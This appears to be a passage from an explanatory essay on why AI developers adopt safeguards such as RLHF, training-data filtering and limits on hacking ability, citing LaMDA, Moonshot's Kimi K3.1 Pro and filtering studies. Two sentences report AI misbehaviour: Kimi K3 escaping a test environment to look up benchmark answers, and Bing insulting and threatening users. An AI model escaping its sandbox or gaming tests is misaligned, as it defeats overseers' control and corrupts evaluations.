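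Christiano also expected cruder substitutes for RLHF to work nearly as well. Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano thought the difference was real but modest. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

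Meta tested imitation more directly in 2023 with LIMA, a model it trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Raters found LIMA's answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65 percent of cases. LIMA was less reliable on safety, responding safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, though only 13 of its training examples dealt with safety. The results suggest that imitation could produce a good chatbot and that more safety examples might have made LIMA safer.

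Christiano's critics thought average quality was the wrong measure. They argued that two chatbots can score almost the same on ordinary tests and still differ a lot in how much trouble they cause when provoked. Their example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023, and which they suspected Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that imitation would have been enough for a nervous company. But Bing is weak evidence for it, because the critics were relying on an outsider's guess about its training, and because Bing could also search the web, which gave mischievous users another way to influence it.

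Google's LaMDA is better evidence that substitutes for RLHF were available. In January 2022, Google described how crowdworkers had labelled the chatbot's answers for safety and how it had trained LaMDA to predict those labels. LaMDA generated several answers, discarded any whose predicted safety was too low, and picked the best of the rest. Google did this without RLHF, almost a year before ChatGPT. LaMDA and InstructGPT shared some of the same safety aims but pursued them with different techniques, as the pressure explanation predicts.

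The last disagreement was about timing. One critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano rejected this because doing something sooner or differently has its own effects. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI company Conjecture, also argued against the idea that advancing capabilities matters little if others will soon do similar work, and quoted Christiano's post as an example of that idea. Conjecture and Christiano both took changes in timing seriously but drew opposite conclusions.

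Christiano had an interest in concluding that his research had done little harm, and his critics were already committed to the opposite view. Even so, judging by LaMDA, large companies would probably have trained chatbots to avoid offensive answers even if RLHF had not existed. It is much less likely that they would all have settled on the same technique by 2023.

### Why Moonshot removed hacking data

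Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October 2026, and published its reasons. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model got better at hacking during training, although Moonshot hadn't set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in a late stage of general training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

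Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without these cuts. Each model received a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with its source code and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of two other models on the same test.

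| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. But they reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points), so anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a model that is very good at hacking.

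Moonshot told reporters that it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It also argued that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software. According to Maier, Moonshot pointed out that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The scores fit the stated aim fairly well, since the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. The cuts also did little commercial harm, because K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents and could still compete for programmers.

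Moonshot had been under pressure for months. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. The same month, NIST published results from joint American and British tests in which K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In August K3 drew more scrutiny when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

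China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools only a week before the release. Moonshot must have removed the data before it finished training, so the proposal can't have prompted the decision unless the company knew about it in advance. A wave of software vulnerabilities nicknamed "Black October" also came too late to prompt it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, shows how unsettled the debate was that month. He had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been mostly fine if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model. By the end of October he largely stood by this, but nervously.

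The idea of removing dangerous material from training data had been public for more than a year. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) gave a detailed recipe for removing knowledge related to biological weapons. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in the more selective version a small classifier then decided which ones to drop. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered text, then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards, with no visible loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

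Open-weight developers need safeguards that resist later training, because users can remove refusals from a model they have downloaded. But Moonshot didn't follow the method closely. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot was removing material from later stages of training rather than starting again from filtered text. It was also trying to limit hacking ability rather than knowledge about pathogens. Facts about a pathogen appear in fairly few documents, while much of what a hacker needs is ordinary coding skill. This may be why the cuts had such a limited effect.

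Neither explanation fully accounts for this case. Published research showed that filtering could work on open models, and Moonshot may well have known of it. But research on filtering had focused mainly on biology and other weapons, while Moonshot acted on hacking, the risk that governments and journalists were worried about in 2026. No law, customer or app store is known to have demanded the cuts, so the most likely outside pressure was concern about Moonshot's reputation and future restrictions. Moonshot's staff may also have thought it wrong to release the stronger version.

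OpenAI planned to let only a limited group of testers use Astra's most powerful hacking abilities, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. OpenAI can do this because it hosts Astra itself, whereas Moonshot has to change its model before people download it. Both companies limit help with hacking, but each chose a technique that suits the way it sells its models.

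Moonshot's standard for a safe release resembles what other developers had published. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described how the company had trained its open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, then compared it with existing open and closed models. In July 2026, Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling would add much to the risk that open models already posed. Moonshot may have picked up the idea from either company. The standard is also convenient for anyone who wants to release a model, because each new release makes the next one look less dangerous by comparison. Thinking Machines acknowledged part of this problem, writing that it isn't enough for a model to leave the frontier of dangerous abilities unchanged.

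### What people inside companies say

People who work on responsible AI have described what persuades their employers to act. Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) and found that some teams had no good way to look for unfair behaviour and learned of it from customer complaints or bad press. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) and found that most organisations reacted to outside forces such as the media and regulators. They also found that much of the work depended on individuals who cared about it and often did it on top of their official jobs.

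These accounts support the pressure explanation, and they come from people who had seen budgets approved and refused. But staff who want more resources have a reason to say their employers do too little until someone embarrasses them. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT and dealt mainly with fairness. A manager who ignores a biased hiring tool until a newspaper writes about it might take biological weapons more seriously. Also, 61 interviews with people who agreed to talk don't give a reliable estimate of how often press attention matters more than personal conviction.

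Microsoft and Alphabet say something similar to their investors, warning in their annual reports that problems with AI could damage their reputations and expose them to legal liability. These warnings are weak evidence of what managers fear, because lawyers tend to list every plausible risk in case shareholders sue. They do at least show that the companies recognise the connection.

Safety documents tend to give more high-minded reasons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) presents its protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as a way to meet a standard in the company's safety framework. But Anthropic wrote that framework, so citing it doesn't explain why the company wanted the protections. Anthropic also has an interest in appearing principled, since caution is part of its brand. Meta's remark that reinforcement learning saved time and money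 is easier to believe, because it doesn't make the company look noble.

### Safeguards built without a recipe

If several rivals built the same safeguard before anyone had published instructions, they can't have copied it from a paper. Filtering weapons knowledge out of training data is close to such a case. When O'Brien and colleagues published their method in August 2025, several leading developers had already mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how they did it or how well it worked. OpenAI disclosed the same month that gpt-oss had used filters built for GPT-4o, which it had released in May 2024.

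Anthropic published a similar experiment about a week after O'Brien's team. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of classifier for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and chose a small one that they had trained on labelled examples. With filtering, a medium-sized model scored 30.8 percent on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, compared with 33.7 percent without it. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. They described the O'Brien team's research as concurrent with theirs.

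The two teams of 2025 probably worked out the details independently, but the general idea was already public. OpenAI had explained in 2022 how it removed violent and sexual pictures from DALL·E 2's training data, and Google had altered PaLM 2's training data to reduce toxicity. The teams also had some connection to each other. Geoffrey Irving helped to write one paper, and Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper on RLHF, helped to write the other. People in the same profession, with the same worries and many of the same colleagues, could easily reach the same answer without copying a method or waiting for a customer to complain.

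LaMDA's safety filter and GPT-4's rule-based rewards are the other plausible cases, though there are similar doubts about how independent they were. There may be many more that nobody outside the companies knows about. Anthropic removed proprietary information, details that could help attackers and preliminary analyses from the public version of its safeguards report. Even O'Brien and colleagues, who released their code and models, withheld the dangerous text they had filtered out.

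Companies also share methods privately. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons that it had developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. It promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum. If another member of the forum now introduces a nuclear filter, outsiders may mistake it for an independent response to pressure when the engineers had learned from Anthropic.

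Secrecy can also make independent work look like copying. Suppose five developers independently build the same filter, and one of them publishes a paper about it. When the other four describe their own filters, they will probably cite that paper, since researchers normally acknowledge earlier publications. Anyone who reconstructed the history from citations would then wrongly conclude that the four had copied the developer that published.
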